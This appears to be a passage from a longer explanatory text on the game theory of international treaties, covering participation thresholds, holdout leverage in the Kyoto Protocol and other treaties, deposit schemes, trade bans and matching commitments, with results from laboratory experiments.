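Suppose six countries each start with 10 and can cut their pollution at a cost of 10. Each country's cut brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 4.5. These numbers come from an experiment by McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*. A country that cuts alone loses 5.5, so without a treaty no country cuts.

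Suppose some of the states form a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group. Two members would gain 9 between them from a cut that costs 10, so they do nothing. Three would gain 13.5, so they all cut.

| Members | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with | A member that left would end with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 23.5 | 10 |
| 4 | 18 | 28 | 23.5 |
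| 5 | 22.5 | 32.5 | 28 |
| 6 | 27 | | 32.5 |

Three is the only size at which the treaty achieves something and no member wants to leave. If one of the three left, the other two would stop cutting, and the leaver's payoff would drop from 13.5 to 10. In a larger treaty the others would keep cutting, so a member would gain by leaving. On average, the six countries would be better off in a treaty of six than with three inside and three outside, but each would rather be the only one outside.

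Most economic models of environmental treaties are similarly gloomy. Finus (2004) notes in *Modesty pays* that the standard model helps explain why cooperation is difficult but can't account for treaties with high participation, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. In laboratory experiments reported in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm also found that few players joined a coalition when its members had to do what was best for the coalition as a whole.

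A rule requiring all six countries to join changes one number in the table. A country that left the treaty of six would now end with 10 instead of 32.5, because the treaty would lapse. Every member is pivotal, so none wants to leave. As with a refund, there is still an equilibrium in which nobody joins, because one ratification can't bring the treaty into force. The rule also works only if the other five would give up when the sixth refuses. But each of the five would end with 22.5 by going ahead and only 10 by giving up, so the sixth may expect them to draw up a new treaty for five.

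### Choosing the number

States have to agree on the threshold before anyone ratifies, and some of them may not intend to join. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in the working paper that became *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), asked why such states would accept a rule at all. In their model, countries set the threshold before deciding whether to sign, and they choose one that some but not all of them will join under. In the six-country example, a country that plans to stay out ends with 23.5 if three others join and 32.5 if a rule makes five join, so it has reason to favour a demanding rule for the others. A country that doesn't yet know whether it will join also does better under a larger treaty, expecting an average of 18.5 from a treaty of three, about 24 from a treaty of five and 27 from a treaty of six.

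Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2014), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, studied treaties among countries that are not identical. They found that requiring every country to join would be efficient, but that a country with enough bargaining power can obtain a rule that leaves it room to free ride. Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, describe a model by Harstad in which there may be no threshold that beats every other in a majority vote.

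Even when every country would benefit from a treaty, there is also a reason not to require all of them to join: nobody knows which ones will manage to ratify. *Creating a good atmosphere* (Black, Levi and de Meza, 1993) models this kind of uncertainty. In a simple version with the same six countries, each has some chance, independent of the others, of being able to get the treaty through its parliament. Suppose that if enough of them can, exactly the required number ratify. Each member's cut is worth a net 17 to the six countries together.

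| Ratifications required | Expected total gain if each country has an 80% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 61 | 67 | 68 |
| 5 | 56 | 75 | 85 |
| 6 | 27 | 54 | 96 |

Requiring all six is best only when ratification is nearly certain. At 80% it is the worst choice in the table. Black and colleagues concluded that the best ratification level varies fairly little with circumstances, and that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects. The second conclusion seems to conflict with the results for large groups on the dark street, but the difficulty there was that households could not tell whether they were pivotal, whereas governments can see who has already ratified.

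### Voting on a threshold in the laboratory

McEvoy and colleagues had 72 students play the six-country game 20 times in groups of six. In each round, the players first voted on how many members the agreement would need, and the most popular number won. They then decided whether to join, and could see how many others had already joined or refused. Every player's contribution was worth having in half the groups, while in the other half contributions beyond the third were worth nothing, so only three players needed to join.

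| | All six needed for the best result | Three enough |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the group adopted the best threshold | 72% | 49% |
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 85% | 47.5% |
| Success rate when the group had adopted the best threshold | 95% | 47.5% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 69% |

Agreements almost always succeeded when everybody had to join, but when three members were enough, players often refused to be one of the three. With equal payoffs, the third member would have gained 3.5 by joining, while each outsider gained 13.5, and many preferred that nobody gain anything. The three-member rule failed in 31 of the 59 cases in which groups adopted it. In 18 of those failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for the rule. Groups also chose a six-member rule about a quarter of the time, although the last three contributions were wasted.

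McEvoy and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unequal outcomes, and suggest that real treaties may have inefficiently high thresholds for the same reason. Their percentages are rough because they come from only twelve groups, each with the same members throughout.

Gerber and colleagues imposed the threshold instead of letting players vote on it. Their experiment had 49 groups of four, and each player had 20 tokens. Joining meant putting all 20 into a common account that paid every player 0.4 per token. If all four joined, each ended with 32. If three joined and the fourth gave nothing, the three ended with 24 and the fourth with 44. Agreements formed in 57% of rounds when all four had to join and in 44% when three sufficed. That difference could be chance, but average contributions were significantly higher when all four had to join (13.6 tokens, against 9.3), because the three-member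 rule mostly produced agreements with three members.

Lowering the threshold did not make agreement easier in either experiment. This may not carry over to diplomacy, because nearly two hundred governments with elections and parliaments can't all say yes in the same minute, as four or six students can.

### Holdout leverage and the Kyoto Protocol

Holdout leverage is the bargaining power a state gains when a treaty cannot take effect without it. Suppose all six countries must ratify, and five have. If the sixth refuses, each of the five loses 17, or 85 in all, so in principle they should be willing to pay up to 85 for its ratification. But the sixth would also lose 17, so its threat to refuse may be a bluff. A holdout can extract more if it hardly cares about the treaty, or can make the others think so.

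The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, is the best-known case. It set emission limits for industrialised countries. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including from industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. According to an official table from the conference, the United States produced 36.1% of those emissions, the fifteen members of the European Union together 24.2%, Russia 17.4%, Japan 8.5%, Canada 3.3%, Poland 3.0%, Australia 2.1% and the remaining countries in the table 5.3%.

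Holdouts could block the Kyoto Protocol if they accounted for more than 45% of industrialized countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, so no country could block it alone. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, other holdouts with more than 8.9% could together block it.

| Countries staying out | Most the others can reach | Enough for 55%? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
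| United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes, barely |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |
| United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | No |
| United States, Australia and Canada | 58.5% | Yes |

Once the United States left, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. It could still take effect without Japan, but only if all the remaining countries ratified, which would bring the total to 55.3%. Australia was wavering and refused the following year, so in practice the protocol needed Japan as well.

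Japan and Russia both got better terms in 2001. The protocol let countries count some of the carbon absorbed by their managed forests towards their targets, up to a cap. At talks in Bonn that July, Japan obtained a cap of 13 million tonnes of carbon a year. This was nearly 4% of its 1990 emissions, and its whole target was a 6% cut. Russia received a cap of 17.6 million tonnes in Bonn but objected, and negotiators raised it to 33 million in Marrakesh that November.

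Japan ratified in June 2002. By the end of that year, the countries that had ratified accounted for about 44% of the emissions, and only ratification by Russia or the United States could bring the total past 55%. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms with Russia for its entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said the same day that Russia would speed up its move towards ratifying Kyoto. Russia ratified in November 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

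Much of this, though not all, was probably conceded to win two pivotal votes. Canada received a forest cap of 12 million tonnes, nearly as much as Japan's, although the others could have brought the protocol into force without it. Russia also had its own reasons to want the protocol in force. Its emissions had collapsed along with the Soviet economy, its target was only to stay at the 1990 level, and it could sell the difference. The departure of the United States, which would have been the biggest buyer, made those sales less valuable and a Russian refusal more believable. The European Union was just as pivotal as Russia, since the others could reach only 39.7% without it and the United States, but it had little leverage because everyone knew that it wanted the treaty.

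### Five treaties compared

| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Opened for signature | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | 11 ratifiers with two-thirds of 1986 world consumption of the controlled substances | September 1987 | January 1989 |
| Nuclear test-ban treaty | All 44 named states | September 1996 | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 ratifiers, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide | March 1998 | February 2005 |
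| Paris Agreement (climate) | 55 ratifiers with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | April 2016 | November 2016 |
| High Seas Treaty | 60 ratifiers | September 2023 | January 2026 |

The test-ban treaty, which prohibits all nuclear explosions, has the strictest condition. It takes effect only when all 44 states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors have ratified it. More than 170 states have ratified, but nine of the 44 are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

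Any one of the 44 states can block the treaty by not ratifying, but none of the nine missing states can now bring it into force alone. If China ratified tomorrow, the treaty would still lack eight states, so China would gain only goodwill. This failure is stable for the same reason as on the street where too few households have pledged for any one of them to matter. Failure was likely from the start because all 44 states had to ratify. Even if each had had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify was only about 10%.

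The Paris Agreement took effect in just over six months under a rule almost the same as Kyoto's, except that its 55% threshold applied to emissions from the whole world. China had about 20% of these and the United States about 18%, so even the two together couldn't have blocked it. Joining Paris also required less, since each country sets its own target. A treaty's quick entry into force is therefore weak evidence of how much it will achieve.

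A landlocked country's ratification counts as much toward the High Seas Treaty's threshold as that of a country with a large fishing fleet, so the threshold is easy to reach without the states whose conduct matters most. However, 40 more states joined within about a year of the sixtieth ratification, even though their ratifications were no longer needed for the treaty to take effect. The High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026) points to one motive, since only states that have ratified can vote on the treaty's rules. The treaty's first conference is due in January 2027.

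A low threshold like this one gets a treaty started but does nothing to discourage a sixty-first state from free riding. A high threshold makes more states pivotal and gives each of them a veto, but it also delays the treaty. The Doha Amendment, which extended Kyoto's limits to cover 2013 to 2020, needed acceptance by 144 states and took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

### Ways around a holdout

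Counting states' shares, as the Montreal, Kyoto and Paris rules do, keeps a treaty from taking effect without the states that matter most. It also lets one large state stand in for several small ones. A state's power to block the treaty depends on the total used to calculate the shares. With a threshold of 55%, a state can block a treaty alone only if its share is above 45%, but one departure can quickly give the next-largest state a veto, as happened with Kyoto.

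Negotiators could also require a set number of listed states to join, rather than all of them. A test-ban treaty that needed any 35 of its 44 listed states would already have met its condition. But it would bind the states that least need binding, and a ban without the United States, China and Russia would not be the good the negotiators wanted. This rule works better for greenhouse gases, because a tonne cut in one country does roughly as much for the climate as a tonne cut in another.

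States may also agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy, opened for signature in December 1994 and took effect in April 1998. Signatories agreed to apply it in the meantime as far as their own laws allowed. Russia signed but never ratified it, yet in 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Provisional application weakens a holdout's leverage because the others no longer wait for that state to join. But it also gives up the protection of the threshold, because states that start early take on the treaty's obligations whether or not enough others join.

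Gerber and colleagues tested a planned fallback to a lower threshold. If the four players failed to agree unanimously, they got a second chance in which three were enough. Agreements formed in 53% of rounds, no more often than under strict unanimity, and contributions were no higher. Players were less willing to form a group of three after a failed attempt at four than when three had been the rule all along, perhaps because they had learned from the failure that somebody meant to free ride.

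The Treaty of Tlatelolco, agreed in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from Latin America and the Caribbean. It was to take effect only after every state in the region and several outside powers had ratified it, but any state that ratified could waive those conditions for itself. Most did, so the treaty was in force among them from 1969. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver and were not bound until 1994.

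## Making conditional pledges hold between states

After a treaty takes effect, its members still have to do what they promised. Backers of a crowdfunding campaign cannot go back on their pledges, because the site charges them when the campaign succeeds. The site and the law behind it do four jobs that no single institution does for sovereign states.

| What a crowdfunding site supplies | What states can use instead |
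|---|---|
| Custody of the money | A deposit with a neutral fund |
| Automatic release if the target is met | Each state's own performance, checked by inspectors |
| Automatic refund if the target is missed | Obligations that start only when enough states have joined, then a right to suspend or withdraw |
| Courts that enforce the contract | Reactions by other members, such as smaller cuts or trade bans |

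Before the threshold is met, the lack of a refund does little harm, because states that have ratified have usually spent nothing yet. Afterwards, if another member breaks its word, a country that has closed its coal plants or scrapped its missiles can't recover what it gave up and can only stop making further sacrifices.

Victor, in *Enforcing International Law*, describes a "standard model" of environmental treaties in which states agree on commitments first, put off enforcement, and then rely on soft enforcement measures or none. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, thought the Kyoto negotiators should have started by asking what kind of agreement they could enforce.

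### Leaving and suspending

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Under the Convention, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, unless its text provides otherwise. This weakens the case for minimum participation rules. In the six-country example, a cut costs a country 10 and brings every country 4.5, so each ends with 27 if all six cut. A country that left would end with 10 if the treaty lapsed, but with 32.5 if the other five remained bound.

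Negotiators can write a treaty so that it lapses if too many parties withdraw. The Genocide Convention, for instance, would lapse if withdrawals left it with fewer than 16 parties. As with a minimum participation rule, though, such a clause deters a state from leaving only if it expects the others not to sign a new treaty.

Most treaties let members leave after giving notice. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it then requires a year's notice. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea claimed to do in 2003. Canada, whose emissions were far above its Kyoto target, gave notice in December 2011. Its withdrawal from the protocol took effect a year later, about two weeks before the target period ended.

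Penalties for cheating are weaker when members can easily leave an agreement. *Not just carrots and sticks*, published in The Loop, describes how Japan left the International Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling after pressure to comply with its rules. Barrett argues that the worst cheating a member is likely to attempt is to behave like a non-member, so a credible punishment big enough to keep countries in will also be big enough to deter cheating.

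The Vienna Convention also allows states to respond to a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The other members can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone. A member that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. Any other member can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party, as secret rearmament might under a disarmament treaty. A member must notify the others and, except in urgent cases, give them at least three months to object.

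Suspending obligations after a breach limits a state's further losses but doesn't recover past ones. No one has to rule on the breach first, so a state can use an accusation as an excuse to suspend. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, Russia suspended its own, and the treaty ended that August.

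### Deposits

A deposit is the closest equivalent to escrow, in which a third party holds an asset until a condition is met or fails. Gerber and Wichardt (2007) proposed a two-stage deposit scheme in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, the working paper behind their 2009 article. In the first stage, every country is asked to pay a deposit to a neutral fund. If any country refuses, the fund returns all the deposits and there is no agreement. If all pay, the second stage begins, and each country gets its deposit back only after it has made the promised cut.

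Suppose all six countries have paid a deposit of D. The table shows what one of them ends with.

| | Other five cut | Other five do not |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and recover the deposit | 27 | 4.5 |
| Do not cut and lose the deposit | 32.5 − D | 10 − D |

Cutting is better in both columns if the deposit, D, is more than 5.5, which is the cost of the cut, 10, minus the 4.5 that the country gets back from its own cut. Gerber and Wichardt's general condition is that the deposit must exceed the difference between a country's cost per unit and its own benefit per unit, multiplied by the number of units it has promised. This doesn't depend on the benefits to other countries, so a deposit just over 5.5 can protect a gain of 17 for each country.

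With such a deposit, making the cut is a dominant strategy, and the threshold problem moves to the first stage. That stage works like any assurance contract that needs unanimity. Paying the deposit is weakly dominant, but equilibria remain in which two or more countries refuse, and any one country can hold out for better terms.

The scheme also ties up money. A country with only 10 to spend can't deposit 5.5 and still pay 10 for the cut. Gerber and Wichardt suggest splitting the cut into steps, so that a country might deposit a little over 2.75, make half the cut for 5, then recover the deposit and use it for the next half.

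The fund can keep a country's deposit unless the country proves that it did its share, which is easier than collecting a fine afterwards. But states must trust whoever holds the money. When Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, they showed that outsiders can withhold a large state's assets, and they probably made other governments warier of keeping theirs where others could freeze them. The deposit must also be worth more to a state than what it would gain by breaking its promise, which may be impossible when the gain is a military advantage.

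Restraint over many years needs a deposit that lasts as long. In *Refundable Deposits*, Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026) study games with a known last round, in which cooperation normally unravels from the end. In their scheme, players can add to a refundable stake after each round, and lose all of it if they ever deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the stake must at least equal the temptation to cheat in the last round, which for the six countries is again 5.5. In most of the prisoner's dilemmas that the paper takes from earlier studies, players could build up the stake in two or three rounds.

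Paying early costs countries more than paying late. If countries value money 10% less for each year they wait, and the fund pays no interest, locking up 5.5 for ten years costs a country about 3.6. Paying in the last year costs almost nothing, but the country then has no stake to lose in the earlier years. Salizzoni and colleagues recommend early payments where early withdrawal is the main danger, as in international agreements.

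A small stake is enough in their basic scheme only because one deviation ends everybody's cooperation. If the other five countries kept cutting after a breach, the offender would gain 5.5 in every remaining year, and the stake would have to cover the total, about 55 over ten years. Somebody must also observe what the players do and stick to the refund rule, so the scheme, in the researchers' words, "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it".

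### Deposits and fines in the laboratory

*Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2013) tested deposits with laboratory players. Contributions rose significantly when the agreement required everybody to join, according to *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025). *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (Cherry and McEvoy, 2017) also found gains when players were unsure how large the benefits would be.

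Making members pay for enforcement can reduce how much of a public good they provide. In experiments by McEvoy and co-authors (2008), groups provided less when members could cheat and had to pay for enforcement than when nobody could cheat. This was partly because paying for enforcement raised the number of members a stable agreement needed. Requiring everyone to join raised provision significantly.

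Del Ponte and colleagues' own experiment tested fines that players could avoid. They put 371 students into groups of three for up to 18 rounds. Each student chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 per unit unless a disaster wiped out the round's earnings. The chance of disaster was the group's total divided by 100, then squared, so a total of 50 meant a 25% chance. In some versions, the students pledged limits, voted on them, and then decided individually whether to join the agreement. In some of these, members paid a fine of 8 for each unit above their pledge.

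| | Units per player | Chance of disaster | Expected earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each player does what is best for themselves | 25.8 | 60% | 124 |
| All do what is best for the group | 19.2 | 33% | 154 |

These figures follow from the rules of the game. The fine was just large enough to hold players to the lower amount if they had all joined and pledged it. Most players joined, and most kept their pledges, but they pledged too little restraint. The pledges and fines did not reduce production, and neither did a version in which players rated one another for an environmental prize.

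Fixed penalties that bind the whole group have done better. In the earlier studies that Del Ponte and colleagues review, contributions rose significantly when the penalty was big enough to make free riding unprofitable, while smaller penalties had mixed results. *When Does Informal Enforcement Work?* reached a similar conclusion in an experiment where players could stay out of an agreement or join and cheat. According to its abstract, punishing cheats did not improve compliance on its own, but compliance improved significantly when players could also punish those who stayed out.

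### Answering a breach by doing less

States can also do without a fund and punish a breach by reducing their own contributions. This deters cheating only if countries expect the threat to be carried out. Suppose all six countries threaten to stop contributing for good if one of them cheats. If they do so, the cheat gains 5.5 in the first year and loses 17 in every year after that. But the other five also lose 17 a year. All six would be better off forgiving the breach and starting again, so a country that foresees this has little reason to fear the threat.

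Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore looked for agreements that are renegotiation-proof, meaning that the members would not all prefer to drop the punishment when the time came to carry it out. With two countries this can be easy. Suppose each country starts with 10, and a cut costs the country making it 10 and brings each country 6. Both end with 12 if both cut, while a country that cheats ends with 16. As punishment, the cheat must cut alone the next year, ending with 6, while its partner does not cut and ends with 16. The cheat loses 6, more than the 4 it gained, and the partner earns 4 more than usual, so it has no reason to forgive.

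With six countries, punishing a cheat leaves the other five worse off as a group. To cost the cheat more than 5.5, at least two of the five must skip a year's cut while the cheat resumes its own. Those two each gain 1, but the other three each lose 9, for a net loss of 25. The three therefore have good reason to press for forgiveness.

Barrett concluded that agreements can do little when many countries share a resource. In Barrett's *A Theory of International Co-operation* (1998), even three countries can't sustain full cooperation on some problems, while as many as 200 can on others. Large numbers tend to cooperate where it matters least. FAO, the United Nations food agency, published a version of the model in which rich countries pay to conserve biodiversity. In one case, 71 countries could sustain full cooperation, but the gain for a group of 20 was only 0.02. In another, at most three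 countries could sustain it, and the gain for a group of 20 was 1,823.

Heitzig, Lessmann and Zou (2011), in *Self-enforcing strategies to deter free-riding in the climate change mitigation game*, reached a more hopeful result by changing the punishment. They keep the group's total fixed and shift the burden on to the country that fell short:

next year's obligation = target + factor × (own shortfall − average shortfall)

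Suppose each of six countries should cut 30 tonnes a year, the factor is 1.5, and one country falls 12 tonnes short. The average shortfall is 2 tonnes, so the next year that country must cut 30 + 1.5 × 10 = 45 tonnes and the others only 27 each. The total is still 180. If every country complies, the obligations return to 30 the year after. The others have no reason to cancel the punishment, because it saves them money.

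The Kyoto Protocol handled shortfalls differently, adding 1.3 times the missing amount to the offending country's next target. In this example, that would raise the total to 195.6 tonnes, more than the group wants, so all six countries would have a reason to renegotiate. A country that never made up its shortfall would also go unpunished, since the others' obligations did not depend on its conduct.

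Heitzig and colleagues proved that under their rule, no country or group of countries can gain by deviating, even repeatedly. When all countries benefit equally, the factor only has to be large enough to outweigh their impatience, and 1.5 is enough unless they value next year's payoffs at less than two-thirds of this year's. But the proof assumes that every country can see what the others have done and that there is no limit to how far contributions can fall. The following table applies the rule to a country that never cuts.

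| Year | Obligation of the offender | Obligation of each other country |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 114.4 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 173.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 246.2 | −13.2 |

By the fifth year, the five loyal countries would have to pollute more than they would have without any agreement. The theory requires them to follow the rule each year believing that the offender will now come back and make a huge cut, which is hard to believe after four years in which it has not. If the 180 tonnes were also a natural threshold for catastrophe, their smaller cuts would make missing it more certain, and they would suffer as much as the offender.

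### Trade measures

Trade bans avoid part of this difficulty because they don't reduce the public good itself. *Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol (UNEP) required members to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting substances from non-members from January 1990, and exports to them from January 1993. Members also had to list products containing the substances, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-members. A non-member could be exempted if the members found that it was fully complying anyway, so the bans penalized free riding, not non-membership alone.

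A trade ban can turn the decision to join into an assurance game. In the six-country example, a country that joins and cuts is 5.5 worse off, whatever the others do. Suppose an outsider loses 2 for each member that stops trading with it. With two members, it loses 4 and still prefers to stay out, but with three it loses 6 and does better to join. As with the single large lamp, the countries then need only confidence that enough others will take part.

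Trade bans usually hurt the countries that impose them too, so they are usually no more credible than other punishments. Barrett thinks they were credible in this case because of leakage. When members stopped making the chemicals, production could have moved to non-members, so members had their own reasons to block imports from them. The threat also had some effect on countries that had already joined. When Russia indicated that it would not comply, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and according to Barrett this worked.

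It is hard to say how much the bans contributed to the protocol's success, because a threat that works is never carried out. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to comply, and Barrett argues that this made the threat of sanctions fair as well. He was doubtful about copying the bans for climate change, because almost every product causes emissions and he thought it virtually impossible to calculate them for each traded good. The European Union has since tried this for a few goods, and in January 2026 it began putting a carbon price on imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity.

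### Finding out who broke the promise

A crowdfunding site can confirm that a card payment went through, but states need a way to detect breaches, and unreliable detection weakens every punishment described so far. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, each of the six countries must deposit more than 11 instead of 5.5. If inspectors also wrongly condemn an honest country one time in ten, each deposit must exceed 13.75, and an honest country loses about 1.4 on average. In *Enforcing compliance with international environmental agreements using a deposit-refund system*, McEvoy (2013) includes imperfect monitoring among the problems such a scheme must handle.

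The Montreal Protocol requires members to report their production and to license imports and exports, as the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer* describes. Someone still made CFC-11, a banned gas, in the 2010s. Scientists noticed in 2018 because its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected, and they later traced much of the excess to eastern China. Emissions then dropped. Air samples could reveal the emissions because the gas spreads around the world and lasts for decades.

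Inspectors find it harder to detect activity that leaves no such trace. Before the Gulf War of 1991, international inspectors regularly visited the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq secretly tried to enrich uranium at others. A country can prove that it has destroyed a particular missile, but it can't easily prove that it has built no others. Gerber and Wichardt's idea of putting the burden of proof on the depositor therefore suits pledges to pay better than pledges of restraint.

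Inspectors also cannot punish violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency can report a breach of its nuclear safeguards to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

### What a condition adds to a promise

Making a pledge conditional on others acting removes a state's fear of acting alone, which some people argue is enough to make the pledge credible, but it does not penalize a state for breaking its word. In the six-country example, a rule that all six must join makes it safe to ratify. Once all six have joined, however, if the other five keep their promises, a country ends with 27 by keeping its own and 32.5 by breaking it.

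Del Ponte and colleagues describe two experiments that come close to testing this. In the first, from 2016, players could join an agreement that took effect only if everyone joined, but they were then free to ignore it. In the second, from 2018, groups voted on a non-binding list of contributions that needed unanimous approval. Neither arrangement raised contributions, even though players in the second experiment had a threshold to reach.

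A conditional pledge can hold without a deposit or inspector if the country making it knows that breaking it would destroy the good for itself. Barrett and Dannenberg's players nearly always kept their pledges when they knew the exact threshold for catastrophe, but few did when the range of possible thresholds was wide. The six countries' benefits rise steadily with each cut, so once the treaty is in force, no country would lose the good by breaking its pledge unless the others really would stop cutting in response.

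## Matching commitments as an alternative to a threshold

A matching commitment is a promise to contribute in proportion to what others contribute, with no single threshold. A country that breaks an ordinary climate pledge benefits if the others carry on as before, but under matching commitments the others' cuts depend on its own. The matching is mutual, unlike when a wealthy donor matches small gifts.

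Each state chooses a flat contribution, which depends on nobody else, and then adds a fixed fraction of every other state's flat contribution. That fraction is the matching rate, m. Suppose there are n states, and each unit costs its giver c and brings every state b. Without matching, a state contributes only if b is at least c. With matching, one flat unit draws m more from each of the other n − 1 states, so contributing is worthwhile if

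b(1 + m(n − 1)) ≥ c

With five states, b = 0.4 and c = 1, a unit brings the group 2 in total, but the state that pays for it gets back only 0.4. Solving for m gives (1/0.4 − 1)/4 = 0.375. At that rate, one flat unit becomes 2.5 units, which are worth 1 to the state that contributed the first one.

Now suppose each state has 10 to spend and four of them play their full part. The table shows what the fifth ends with.

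| Agreement | Fifth state plays its part | Fifth state makes no flat contribution | Total contributed in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each promises 10, with no condition | 20 | 26 | 40 |
| All five must give 10, or nobody gives | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Matching at 0.375 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Matching at 1 | 20 | 18 | 40 |

At a rate of 0.375, each state's 10 units consist of 4 flat units and 6 in matches. If the fifth state withdraws its flat units, it still owes the 6, and the others each give 8.5 instead of 10. No state has a veto, and most of the good is still provided. The threshold gives the fifth state a much stronger reason to contribute, but only because its refusal would make every other state lose 10 too.

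Matching deals less well with a state that refuses to sign at all. Four states matching at 0.375 get back only 0.85 for each flat unit, so they would stop contributing, and all five would end with 10. The lowest workable rate therefore in effect requires every state to sign. At 0.5 the four can continue alone, but the outsider then ends with 26, more than it would have had by signing. Süring and Weikard (2024), in *Coalition Stability in International Environmental Matching Agreements*, report a general result of this kind by Liu, who found that higher matching rates make an agreement more profitable but less stable.

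### Who commits first, and why anyone believes it

The economist Joel Guttman started this line of theory. In *Understanding Collective Action*, Guttman (1978) predicted that identical people with perfect information would provide the efficient amount of a public good without coercion. In *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, Guttman (1982) specifies that everybody announces a matching rate at the same time, then chooses a flat contribution knowing all the rates.

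In the standard theory, people give less when others give more, so an extra dollar adds less than a dollar to the total. With matching, it adds more than a dollar because others give more in response. If the other members' rates add up to r, a unit of the good costs a contributor only 1/(1 + r), which is 0.4 for the five states. When people's demand for the good doesn't depend on their wealth, Guttman's equilibrium rate is close to 1. At that rate, each flat unit raises every member's contribution equally, so each member weighs its own benefit against an equal share of the group's cost. If each further cut costs more than the last, states matching at a lower rate would cut less than is best for the group.

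Guttman argued that people would keep a promise to match after the others had paid because the parties deal with each other indefinitely, so someone who reneged would gain once and not be believed the next time. He relied on this argument but did not build it into his model. He had the members announce their matching rates at the same time because a member who announced first would take the larger share of the gains, and the other would want to respond with its own offer. In a later experiment, reported in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, he found that people's contributions rose with one another's, contrary to the standard theory.

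Barrett (1990), in *The Problem of Global Environmental Protection*, applied the idea to relations between states, where no global authority can intervene. Barrett suggested that cooperation might emerge if each country explicitly made its actions depend on what others did, or if countries dealt with each other repeatedly.

Boadway, Song and Tremblay (2006), in *Commitment and Matching Contributions to Public Goods*, studied what happens when only some countries can make a believable promise. The table applies their formulas to two identical countries, Rome and Greece, with 100 each. A country's score is the total public good times the money it keeps, divided by 100.

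| Arrangement | Rome gives | Greece gives | Rome's score | Greece's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promises | 33.3 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| Both match, at a rate of 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only Rome can promise to match | 25 | 50 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
| Rome gives 25 if Greece gives 75, and otherwise nothing | 25 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Rome gives 44.4 if Greece gives 55.6, and otherwise each suits itself | 44.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 44.4 |

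When both can commit, the outcome is efficient. When only Rome can, it sets a matching rate of 0.5 and stops making flat contributions, which leaves Greece worse off than with no promises. *Pareto Improvement through Unilateral Matching of Public Good Contributions* (2014) explains this paradox and shows that a commitment device can avoid it. For instance, if Rome promised to keep giving its original 33.3 and also matched at a rate of 0.2, both countries would gain, scoring about 46 and 49.

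The last two rows are threshold offers. Both are efficient, so one country can secure the right amount of the good with a single all-or-nothing offer. But Rome takes the whole gain, and the size of that gain depends on what Greece could get by refusing. In the fourth row, Greece must believe that Rome would give nothing if Greece refused, which is hard to believe because Rome would be hurting itself. In the last row, Rome does slightly worse than it would by matching.

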